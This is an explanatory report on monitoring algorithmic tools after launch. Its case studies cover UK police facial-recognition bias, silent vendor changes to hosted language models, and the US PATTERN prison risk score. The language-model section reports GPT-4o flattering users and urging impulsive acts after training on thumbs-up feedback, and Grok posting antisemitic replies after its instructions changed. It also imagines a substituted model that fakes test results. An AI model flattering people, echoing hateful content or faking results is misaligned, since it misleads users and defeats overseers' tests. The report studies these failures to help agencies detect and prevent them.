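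In November 2026 the inspectorate reported on how this checking works in practice. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), summarising the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectorate's finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some had not done enough to corroborate a match before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. These lapses may be rare, but they matter because the chiefs had justified the lower threshold by pointing to these checks and had already reissued the training.

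The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. The mix of images may have changed since 2024, but a rate so far above 14% suggests that nobody had restored the higher threshold.

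### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers' photographs. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, at every threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 on Idemia's own scale, the algorithm found everyone who was in the database and returned nobody when the person was absent. Cognitec's algorithm had no such threshold, because avoiding all false matches meant missing 8% of the people it should have found.

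Outside that range, the algorithm made errors and its accuracy differed between groups. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 5% overall, 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those over 41. The laboratory reported no significant difference by sex or ethnicity at that threshold. At 7,727, the algorithm listed the right person for 95.2% of white people and 90.2% of Black women.

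The new algorithm showed no bias on clear photographs at the right threshold, but the Home Office calls it "without bias" with no such limits in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Blurred stills and a much larger database could shift or remove the range of safe thresholds, and a test with only 60 Black women could miss a low rate of false matches. Police will need to repeat the measurements on real probe images once the algorithm is in use, and again whenever someone changes the threshold.

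The new algorithm is also late. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to begin operational testing early in 2026 and expected the algorithm to be in use that year. By November 2026 it was promising that forces could start adopting the algorithm in 2027. At the reported rates, police had by then run about 600,000 searches since the reversal. An interim upgrade may have been possible, since the database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current. Cognitec told Biometric Update that its upgrades had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*), but the laboratory tested only the old version.

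### What a binding trigger would have changed

UK equality law required the police to consider the disparity (to have "due regard" to it), but nothing in the published account suggests that any rule required them to keep the higher threshold. The council that raised the threshold could lower it again in private, after hearing from the forces that wanted more leads.

A reassessment trigger, written before launch, could have set a maximum false positive rate for every group and kept the stricter setting in place until the tool met that limit. To get the old threshold back, forces would then have had to show that the lost leads were real. Instead, critics had to show that people had been harmed, without access to the records. The regulator would have learned about the bias some 14 months earlier if there had been a duty to notify it. Keeping the stricter setting would also have given forces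 a strong reason to press for an upgrade.

Such a rule might also have let some offenders go unidentified. It could have made an exception for crimes such as murder or child abuse, allowing the lower threshold if a second operator independently checked the candidates. This would have been a narrower change than restoring the old setting for every search.

The choice of measure would have mattered because lowering the threshold reduced the ratio between the groups' false positive rates but increased the difference. In the laboratory's figures, the rate for Black women was about 99 times that for white women at a threshold of 0.80, 12 times at 0.75 and 5 times at 0.70, while the difference grew from 10 percentage points to 35 and then 57. A police force bound by a limit on the ratio could therefore have moved closer to compliance by lowering the threshold, even though this would have produced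 far more false matches for both groups. A cap on each group's own false positive rate avoids this problem.

A public body can also stop using a system voluntarily, though a binding rule matters most when the people who would have to stop value the tool. Essex Police, for example, paused its live facial recognition after finding possible accuracy and bias problems, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

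In November 2026 the government announced plans for compulsory independent bias testing and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. These safeguards would be stronger than any in place in 2024, but testing changes little unless the law also sets out what happens after a bad result. William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics as the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asked who would decide whether a particular use of the technology was acceptable. That will not be settled until the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament.

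## Hosted language models: when the vendor changes the model

A hosted language model runs on the vendor's servers, so an agency that uses one may not know when it has changed, whereas the police chiefs changed the face search threshold themselves. Staff still open the same chatbot, or the agency's software still calls a model by the same name, even though a different system now produces the answers.

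OpenAI and xAI both published accounts of chatbot changes that went wrong in 2025. The accounts show how a faulty change can reach users. Neither chatbot was making decisions for a public body, but the US government was buying from both companies that year.

### What can change behind the same name

A language model uses its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The vendor adds a system prompt (standing instructions) and filters that block some requests and replies. A router sends each request to a particular model or server, and serving software runs the calculations.

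A change to any of these can alter the answers. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use the term "silent updates" for changes that affect users but that the vendor does not disclose. Several of the examples below come from that paper, and the routing errors come from *Test Before You Deploy* (2026).

| Part | Example of a change or difference |
|---|---|
| Weights | DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months |
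| System prompt | xAI's Grok posted antisemitic replies after old instructions returned to use |
| Safety filters | Microsoft's Azure adds a default filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service lacks |
| Routing | Errors at one vendor affected up to 16% of requests |
| Serving software | Together AI runs an open model at reduced numerical precision, while Groq does not publish the precision it uses for the same model |

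Running a model at lower numerical precision costs less but can change some of its answers. Some of these changes are deliberate and others are faults, but the customer sees the same product name either way.

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine vendors on what they disclose. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only five document a way to keep using a fixed one. Only two publish a list showing which version each general name currently points to. None of the seven vendors with a public chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot runs.

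Outsiders could not confirm, for any of the nine vendors, that the model answering a request was the one in the published safety tests. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for instance, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can request dated versions such as the one from 7 August 2025. Outsiders can't tell from the report which dated version produced the results. One person did all the scoring, so individual scores may be debatable, but the researchers searched for counterexamples before recording a zero for every vendor.

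### GPT-4o: an update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two accounts of the episode, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

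The cause lay in the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it added that the update had changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no measurements of each change's contribution.

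OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it. Automated tests of skills and behaviour generally gave good results, and a small group of ChatGPT users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and also covered some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were positive, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

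The trial with users was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to please people will tend to get good ratings from them. OpenAI's written principles already discouraged flattery, but the company had no release test for it.

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear to OpenAI from how people used the new version and from their feedback. Late that night the company edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, users had the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again, so an agency that tested ChatGPT every Wednesday would have missed the episode.

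OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let behaviour problems block a release even when other metrics were good. It also promised to consider adding a trial phase with volunteers, and to announce subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has kept its promises.

### Grok: when the instructions change

xAI's two incidents involved the instructions given to Grok and not, as far as its statements show, the model's weights. Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. The bot began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, even when people had asked about a baseball player's salary, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In February, xAI had blamed another unapproved change for Grok's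 brief censorship of sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump.

In a statement carried by IT-Online, xAI said the May change had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop staff from editing them without review, and set up a team to monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

Less than eight weeks later, the bot praised Hitler. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to the surrounding code late on 7 July had brought old instructions back into use. xAI's staff saw the bad replies the next morning and ran experiments to find which lines were responsible. They identified one that described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and others that told it to reflect the tone of a post and reply like a human. When a thread contained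 hateful posts, the bot went along with them.

The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company froze Grok's public account, but people could still talk to the bot in a private tab, as Gold reported in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*.

The measures promised in May would have done little to prevent this. A rule about who may edit the prompt does not cover a code update that changes which instructions the bot receives. Publishing the prompts did not help either, because the programmer Simon Willison noticed that the sentence about political correctness was missing from their published history. The monitoring may have shortened the incident, but the bot still ran for most of a day.

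xAI had also made a change in public shortly before. Over the 4 July weekend it told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. The two changes came so close together that outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

About a week after the July incident, the Pentagon chose xAI, along with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, to help it develop uses of AI in national security (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). In September the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for US federal agencies, made Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast available to them for 42 cents per agency until March 2027 (GSA, 2025). FedScoop noted that the deal followed reported delays after controversies at xAI. The Pentagon added Grok to its AI portal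 in August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

The incidents affected the bot on X. An agency's version of Grok may have different instructions, so the incidents do not show that federal staff would have seen the same replies. They are better evidence of how xAI controlled changes to its products, which matters to any customer. The federal announcement names the models without dated versions, and a name like "Grok 4" does not necessarily refer to one fixed model.

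### Detecting a change from outside

A customer can check whether a vendor has changed a model by sending it a fixed set of prompts on a schedule and comparing the answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew attention to such changes in 2023 by comparing versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Critics objected that their study partly confused a change of format with a loss of ability. For example, if a model starts putting formatting marks around its code, a test that runs the unedited reply will fail even though the code is correct. The versions also had different published labels, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, so the study did not show that a vendor had changed a model secretly.

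The critics had a good point about ability, but if an agency's software reads the replies automatically, a new format can break the service as thoroughly as a wrong answer. Scoring format and content separately is safer.

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two answers to the same prompt can differ even when the model has not changed. The customer therefore has to send each prompt several times and compare the full sets of answers, which statisticians call a two-sample test.

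Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers token by token. Suppose an agency collected ten answers to each prompt in January and ten more in March. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which both have the same token. If A is the average count, then

distance = A(January, January) + A(March, March) − 2 × A(January, March)

If answers from the same month agree at 12 positions on average, and answers from different months agree at 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the model hasn't changed, the distance should be close to zero. To check whether 6 could be due to chance, the agency shuffles the January and March labels many times and recalculates the distance each time. If very few shuffles give 6 or more, the model has probably changed.

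With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, this test had a median power of 77%, so it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then used it on four of Meta's Llama models, which nine companies were hosting in summer 2024. They compared the hosted models with the weights Meta had published, and 11 of 31 endpoints (each being one model as served by one company) gave a different pattern of answers. At the 5% false alarm rate used in their simulations, chance would explain only one or two of these. Some endpoints' answers differed more from those of Meta's weights than an entirely different model's would have.

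Each audit cost less than a dollar, but hourly checks on many models would be expensive. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. An agency that relies on a single chatbot could easily afford that, but a researcher monitoring hundreds of endpoints needs a cheaper method.

#### Cheaper tests

Some vendors return log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the model's probabilities for its most likely next tokens. These hold more information than the token the model finally chooses. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and calculated

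S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

They checked 189 endpoints from ten providers hourly over more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. They counted a change only if S rose above 1.0 and was also far outside the endpoint's usual range. An S of 1.0 means a typical token's probability had changed by a factor of about 2.7, so they would have missed many smaller changes. All but three of the 37 involved models whose weights are public, so publishing the weights does not protect a customer who relies on someone else to run the model.

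Nobody confirmed these changes. When the researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

Only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach on one large gateway returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a test that needs only the text of the answers. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the choice between them is. If the model's internal scores for the two tokens differ by d, then

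probability of first token / probability of second token = exp(d / T)

Suppose an update moves d from 0 to 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the split goes from 50:50 to 50.5:49.5, which would take a huge number of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it goes to 88:12. If a prompt has one clear favourite, a low temperature hides a small change, because the model gives the same token before and after it.

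The team used five such prompts per endpoint and sent each one three times a day. If the two tokens are still tied, one prompt has a one-in-four chance of getting the same answer all three times, but the chance that all five prompts do is about one in a thousand. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed and stayed changed. Together AI's public changelog confirms one case. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion.

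The table compares these methods on small, deliberate changes to open models, with costs calculated at GPT-4.1 prices. AUC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher test score than an unchanged one. The last row comes from a later experiment with more models, so its AUC is only roughly comparable.

| Method | What it compares | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Correct answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
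| Model equality testing | Answers to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities for one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | First tokens of answers to five prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 |

Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. An agency that ran a separate test every day, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses e-values to avoid this. An e-value is a score that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. In the simplest version, the agency multiplies the running total by each day's score. If the model never changes, the total has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the agency keeps testing.

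#### What a detected change means

All of these tests can miss changes. The prompt "x" would not normally set off a safety filter, so a vendor could weaken the filter without affecting the result. A vendor could also recognise the test prompts and treat them differently, though it would risk its reputation if anyone found out. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from some models on the gateway the researchers used, which makes one-token tests more expensive there.

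A very sensitive test also detects harmless changes, such as new chips. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues recommend their test as an inexpensive alarm that prompts a fuller investigation. A public body has to include its own safety and fairness tests in that investigation, because a distance between two sets of answers doesn't show which set is better or who is affected.

A host that substitutes another model, as Together AI did, can cause serious problems. Suppose an agency approves a model that fakes its results in 1% of test tasks, and the host later redirects requests to one that fakes them in 20%. The software would keep working, but the agency's approval would rest on tests of a model it no longer uses. Most updates presumably make far less difference, but the agency would have no reason to assume that the replacement was equally honest.

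### Changes on the customer's side

A customer can also change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the customer's own examples. A housing office might use its past letters to teach a model the right tone and vocabulary. This training can change the model's behavior well beyond letter writing. Qi and colleagues put their finding in the title of a 2024 paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To*.

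Gao and colleagues saw a related effect when they fine-tuned a small Llama model on computer code. After a single pass through about 1,000 examples, their test had a better than even chance of detecting a change in how the model continued Wikipedia articles. The test didn't measure whether the change was harmful, but the result suggests that fine-tuning affects more than the intended task. The vendor's safety results apply to the model before fine-tuning, so the housing office would need to check again, for instance, how its version replies to a tenant who mentions suicide.

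How people use a chatbot can change too. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from April 2025 was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It had seen much less of this a year earlier. The change made the model's flattery more dangerous, because flattery is a bigger problem in a conversation about leaving a spouse or stopping a medicine than in one about a spreadsheet.

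A change in the mix of languages can have a similar effect. Suppose a benefits chatbot gives unsafe advice in 1% of English conversations and 5% of conversations in another language. If the second language grows from 5% to 25% of conversations, the overall rate rises from 1.2% to 2.0%, even though the chatbot has not become worse in either language. This is data shift, and a test set with a fixed mix of languages would not detect it. The difference between the two languages is also a fairness gap, which the agency could have found before launch by testing each language separately.

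Longer conversations can expose weaknesses that single questions do not. According to xAI, the July instructions made Grok reinforce whatever views already appeared in a thread. A test using isolated posts would therefore probably have produced milder replies. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory generally did so. An agency can track changes in how people use a model by recording the length, language and subject of conversations, and can add test cases when a new kind of conversation becomes common.

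### Fixed versions and forced retirement

The simplest defence against a vendor's changes is to request a dated version of the model, which is called pinning. Some evidence suggests that this works. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues detected no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including a version of GPT-4o dated August 2024 that they watched from June to December 2025. Over the same months, an Azure endpoint with the undated name "gpt-4o" changed once. This is only one comparison, and the two endpoints also had different hosts.

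A customer who relies on a dated model name still has to trust the vendor not to change what is behind it. Abraham and Bucknall found no public way at any of the nine vendors to verify that the weights, system prompt and filters had stayed the same. The host Replicate comes closest to offering one. It identifies each version by a hash, a code calculated from the version's contents, so a customer can later check that it is getting exactly what it tested. This shows that other companies could offer something similar.

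A customer that pins an old version may miss safety fixes, because vendors change models partly to block newly discovered ways of getting round their safeguards. The old version is also available only until it is withdrawn, which can happen at different times on different hosts. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. Cohere retired one of its models in September 2025, and Amazon kept serving it for another 11 months. A customer that needs more time can sometimes move to another host, but that host may use different filters, so the move requires new tests.

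An agency could instead download an open model and run it on its own computers, so that no vendor could change or withdraw it. The agency would need the hardware and the expertise, and it would become responsible for security fixes.

### Testing before the switch

Notice of a change is useful only if it leaves enough time for testing. Procurement rules or a contract can set a notice period, but the requirement should cover changes to every part of the system that affects its answers. A rule that covered only new models would not have applied to the July Grok update. Abraham and Bucknall propose that vendors disclose changes to system prompts, filters and routing as well as to weights.

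*Test Before You Deploy* recommends "compatibility gates", which are acceptance tests that automatically block an update if it falls short of the customer's safety or performance standards. Someone then has to review it before the customer adopts it. *RADE* (2026) suggests running each update on two sets of requests. One stays the same, so that results are comparable over time, and the other is new, so that it reflects what people are asking now. It also proposes a simple measure of change between versions:

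D = share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes

An outcome here is a type of action, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. Suppose both versions of a benefits chatbot receive the same 1,000 saved requests. The new version refuses 20 that the old one answered and answers 20 that the old one refused. The refusal rate is unchanged, but D is 4% because 40 outcomes changed, and staff can read those 40 requests. If most of the new refusals involve disabled claimants, the update has created a fairness gap that doesn't show up in the overall refusal rate.

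D needs a baseline, because even an unchanged model can produce different outcomes for the same request. If a model refuses a borderline request 30% of the time, two attempts will have different outcomes 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The agency should therefore run the old version twice and compare the results before attributing a difference to the new version. D also misses any change in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same. For example, the flattering version of GPT-4o still answered people's questions, so its D might have been close to zero.

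A small test also cannot rule out infrequent failures. If a model gives no unsafe answers in 300 independent attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the statistical rule of dividing three by the number of attempts. At 50,000 conversations a month, that would be 500 unsafe answers. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the agency would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. It can learn more from each attempt by concentrating on the most dangerous situations, but then the result applies only to those situations.

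The agency should keep the test prompts private, since vendors can tune a model to do well on a known test. It should also save the old version's full answers, because nobody can query that version once the vendor retires it. If a new concern comes up, as flattery did at OpenAI, staff can score the old answers for it to see whether the problem is new.

Contracts can limit the testing of hosted models. Six of the nine vendors that Abraham and Bucknall examined have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read as restricting it, mostly in clauses about competing products. A vendor is unlikely to object when a government customer tests the service it pays for, but an outside auditor or a university might need written permission.

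Even well-designed tests check only for problems that someone has thought of. After testing, an agency can first move a small share of conversations to the new version, have experienced staff read them, and give those staff the authority to stop the switch if something seems wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers correctly suspected a problem but did not have the authority to stop the release.

An agency can return to the old version only while the vendor still offers it. If the new version fails the agency's tests a week before the vendor retires the old one, the agency will have to use a model it has judged unacceptable, unless it has already tested an alternative or its staff can do the work without a model.

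## The US federal prison risk score: a yearly check required by law

US federal prisons use a tool called PATTERN to estimate each prisoner's chance of reoffending. It is a published table of points that changes only when the Justice Department revises it, so it cannot change without notice as a hosted language model can. The First Step Act of 2018 still requires the Attorney General to review and statistically validate the tool every year, look for unwarranted disparities between groups, and publish the results. These reviews have found serious errors in the tool and a racial disparity that grew from one group of prisoners to the next. They have not removed the disparity, and they have fallen behind schedule.

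### How the score works

PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) consists of four instruments, which predict general and violent recidivism separately for men and women. General recidivism ("rearrest" for short) means any new arrest, except for minor traffic offences, or a return to federal custody within three years of release. Violent recidivism counts only arrests for violence.

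Each instrument adds up points for up to 15 items. The developers derived the points from a regression on past releases. In the men's general model, for example, the coefficient was 0.07 for each step to a younger age band, so they added 7 points per step, from 0 for men over 60 to 35 for men under 26. Each total puts the prisoner at minimum, low, medium or high risk, and the higher result from the two instruments becomes the final level.

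A hypothetical man of 28 has a moderate criminal record, a high school diploma, an untreated drug problem and no history of violence or misconduct:

| Item | General | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| Age 26 to 29 | 28 | 16 |
| Criminal history of 4 to 6 points | 16 | 6 |
| High school diploma | −2 | −2 |
| All other items | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 42 | 20 |
| Level | Medium (40 to 54) | Low (8 to 24) |

His final level is medium. He would drop to low by completing one course, which would take 3 points off his general score, or by turning 30, which would take off 7.

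For every 30 days of programmes, eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards early release or a transfer to home confinement or a halfway house. They earn 15 days if they are at minimum or low risk and their risk level has not risen over two assessments. In practice, the Bureau of Prisons gives credits to anyone who stays in good standing, even if no programme is available, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

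The risk level matters even more when prisoners try to use their credits. Those at medium or high risk must petition the warden, and the Bureau approved only 36 of 304 petitions between February 2023 and February 2025. In a year, the man in the example would earn about 120 days of credit at medium risk and probably be unable to use them. At low risk, he could earn up to 180 days and would not need to petition. About 25,000 prisoners who could earn credits were at medium or high risk at the end of 2024.

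### The errors that the first review found

The law gave the developers 210 days, and a government shutdown used up some of them. Prisons began using the score in January 2020. That August, the National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, hired two outside researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to review it. They examined the original data and code, and the institute published their findings in its *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021).

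The published score sheets gave the wrong points for three items and the wrong thresholds for men. The code behind the points had more serious faults. It counted each day in a prison factory job as a separate completed work programme and gave people credit for completing courses they had only joined. It also used age at release, while prison staff score age at assessment.

When the researchers corrected the data and refitted the models, 37 of the 60 weights changed. They then applied a provisional corrected version to everyone in federal prison on 28 November 2020. It moved 5,130 men (4.2%) across the line between low and medium risk, 2,337 up and 2,793 down.

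The faulty version had passed its accuracy tests, with AUCs of .77 to .79, so a yearly calculation of the AUC would probably not have exposed the errors. The researchers found them because the law had led the department to pay someone other than the developers to read the code. They postponed the statistical revalidation until the department had corrected the tool, so the first annual review did not include it.

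The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, published in December 2021, presented a rebuilt tool, version 1.3. It also reported a different kind of error, in scores that staff had worked out by hand. More than 20% of the risk levels staff recorded did not match those a computer calculated from the same prisoners' records. The Bureau automated reassessments in August 2021. It had also reassessed 1,745 prisoners whose levels the score-sheet errors had affected.

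The department adopted version 1.3 in April 2022, but at least one mismatch remained. The Bureau counts prisoners on the waiting list for a high school equivalency course as enrolled, while the developers counted them as not enrolled. This changes a man's score by only one point, but one point can be the difference between low and medium risk.

### Accuracy, and whether scores can fall

The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in fiscal 2019 (October 2018 to September 2019). The AUCs, based on each person's last assessment before release, ranged from .745 to .776, compared with .75 to .79 for people released in fiscal 2014 to 2017, so the tool ranked people nearly as well as before. Among men, 9.6% of those rated minimum risk on the general instrument were rearrested within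 three years, compared with 31.4% of those rated low risk, 58.9% of those rated medium and 77.5% of those rated high.

The instrument for predicting violence also ranks men well, but 68% of the men it placed at medium or high risk were not arrested for violence within three years. This is the usual effect of a low base rate, since only 18.9% of all men were arrested for violence in that time.

The law also requires a test of dynamic validity, which checks whether scores can change during a sentence and whether the changes predict anything. Men's scores on the general instrument fell by 7.5 points on average between their first and last assessments. Getting older accounted for about a third of that fall, and for nearly half of the smaller fall on the violent instrument. On the general instrument, 30.5% of men ended at a lower risk level than they started and 3.0% at a higher one.

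Of the men whose risk level fell, 35.5% were rearrested, compared with 47.4% of those whose level stayed the same and 64.8% of those whose level rose. Among men with the same first score, each point gained since then was associated with about 6% higher odds of rearrest. Changes in the score therefore help predict rearrest, but they don't show that the courses reduce crime, because the men who finish them may be the ones who would have stayed out of trouble anyway.

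There is also a limit to how much a prisoner can do to lower the score. For example, a 35-year-old man in the highest band of criminal history, with a drug problem but no violence, escapes or misconduct on his record, starts at 61 points. If he earns a diploma, completes residential drug treatment and two work programmes, and passes 11 courses, he takes off the maximum of 20 points. That leaves him at 41 points, which is still medium risk, and he will reach low risk at the age of 41.

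Many prisoners cannot get that far. A prisoner's score can stay high because the prison doesn't have enough teachers. GAO found that only 10 of the Bureau's 48 recidivism programmes and one of its 73 other activities lower the score. Over 23% of prisoners completed no programme or activity from 2022 to 2024. In 10 of the 16 case files GAO read, the prisoner had waited more than two years for at least one programme.

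### Testing whether a score means the same for everyone

When version 1.2 went into use, its AUCs were between .75 and .80 in every racial group the developers checked. This made it appear racially neutral, but AUC measures only how well the scores rank people within each group. Each group's AUC would stay the same even if every Black prisoner's score were 10 points too high.

The annual reviews use a better test, called differential prediction. The reviewers fit a logistic regression to the outcomes:

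logit(chance of rearrest) = a + b × score + c

Here c is zero for white prisoners and has a separate value for each other group. If a given score means the same risk for everyone, every c should be close to zero. A negative c means the group's members had fewer rearrests than white prisoners with the same score, so the tool overpredicts their risk relative to that of white prisoners. This regression expresses Chouldechova's definition of calibration. The reviewers also let b vary by group to see whether the gap depended on the score, and it mostly did not.

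To make c easier to interpret, they convert it into an average difference in the chance of rearrest. For the fiscal 2019 releases, the differences from white prisoners on the general instruments were, in percentage points:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | −7.9 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | −4.4 |
| Asian | −9.3 | −9.9 |
| Native American | +12.5 | +11.1 |

All of these are statistically significant except the figure for Asian women, of whom there were only 96.

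The disparity is also visible without a regression. These rearrest rates for men at each level of the general instrument follow from the counts that the National Institute of Justice published:

| Level | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% |
| High | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% |

Native American men rated low risk were rearrested about as often as Black men rated medium risk. If the general instrument decided their final risk level, the Native American men could use their credits under today's rules, while the Black men would have to petition a warden to use theirs.

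The error rates differ even more. Among men who were not rearrested, the general instrument had rated 41% of Black men as medium or high risk, compared with 19% of white men. Part of this gap would exist even if the score were perfectly calibrated, because Black men had a higher rearrest rate (50%, compared with 43% for white men).

The error is in the opposite direction on the men's violent instrument, where Black men were arrested for violence at a rate 4.9 percentage points higher than white men with the same score. Correcting both instruments would therefore lower Black men's general scores and raise their violent ones, and the higher of the two results determines the final level.

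### A gap that grew while the tool stayed the same

The reviewers calculated version 1.3 scores from old records for each year's releases, to follow one unchanged tool over time. On the men's general instrument, they found no significant difference between Black and white men released in fiscal 2014 and 2015. The overprediction was 2 points for fiscal 2016 releases, 3 for 2017 and 6.6 for 2019.

This is a simple case of fairness drift. Prisons began scoring people with PATTERN in January 2020, after all these men had left, so neither staff nor prisoners could have been reacting to the scores. The relation between the men's records and their later arrests must have changed differently for Black and white men. The National Institute of Justice suggests that arrest rates may have shifted by group, but it has not established why.

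For Black women, by contrast, the tool had already overpredicted risk in the data used to build it. Their gap grew from 6.9 to 7.9 points between the fiscal 2018 and 2019 releases, which the institute describes as a continued worsening. The 2019 group included only 1,237 Black women, so a one-point change could easily be chance. The rise among Black men is probably too large to be chance. For Hispanic men, the gap narrowed from about 6 points to just over 4.

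### The new thresholds of 2022

In April 2022 the Attorney General raised the threshold between low and medium risk on both general instruments. The *PATTERN 1.3 Score Sheets* from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers date the new thresholds to 7 May. The change made more prisoners eligible for the extra credits, and a larger share of those eligible came from minority groups. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) reports that racial disparities in eligibility narrowed for every group except Hispanic women, whose eligibility relative to white women stayed the same.

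The department acknowledged that changing the threshold would not correct the differential prediction. A new threshold changes what happens to people with a given score, but not how likely they are to be rearrested. Black and white men who score 38 are now all classified as low risk, but the Black men are still less likely, on average, to be rearrested.

Before the change, the Heritage Foundation's *The First Step Act’s Risk and Needs Assessment Program* had warned against letting PATTERN become a way to shrink the prison population "at the expense of public safety". That worry applies to the new thresholds because they let people with higher scores leave early, and because one of the department's stated aims was to give more people the chance to earn credits. But the validation results, like Kentucky's checklist, cannot show where the threshold belongs, because that depends on how much risk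 the public should accept in return for shorter sentences.

### Five years from release to report

The last people in the fiscal 2019 group left prison in September 2019, so the reviewers had to wait until September 2022 to know who had been arrested within three years. The report came out in August 2024. By then PATTERN had been in use for more than four years, but every published result described people who had left prison before its use began.

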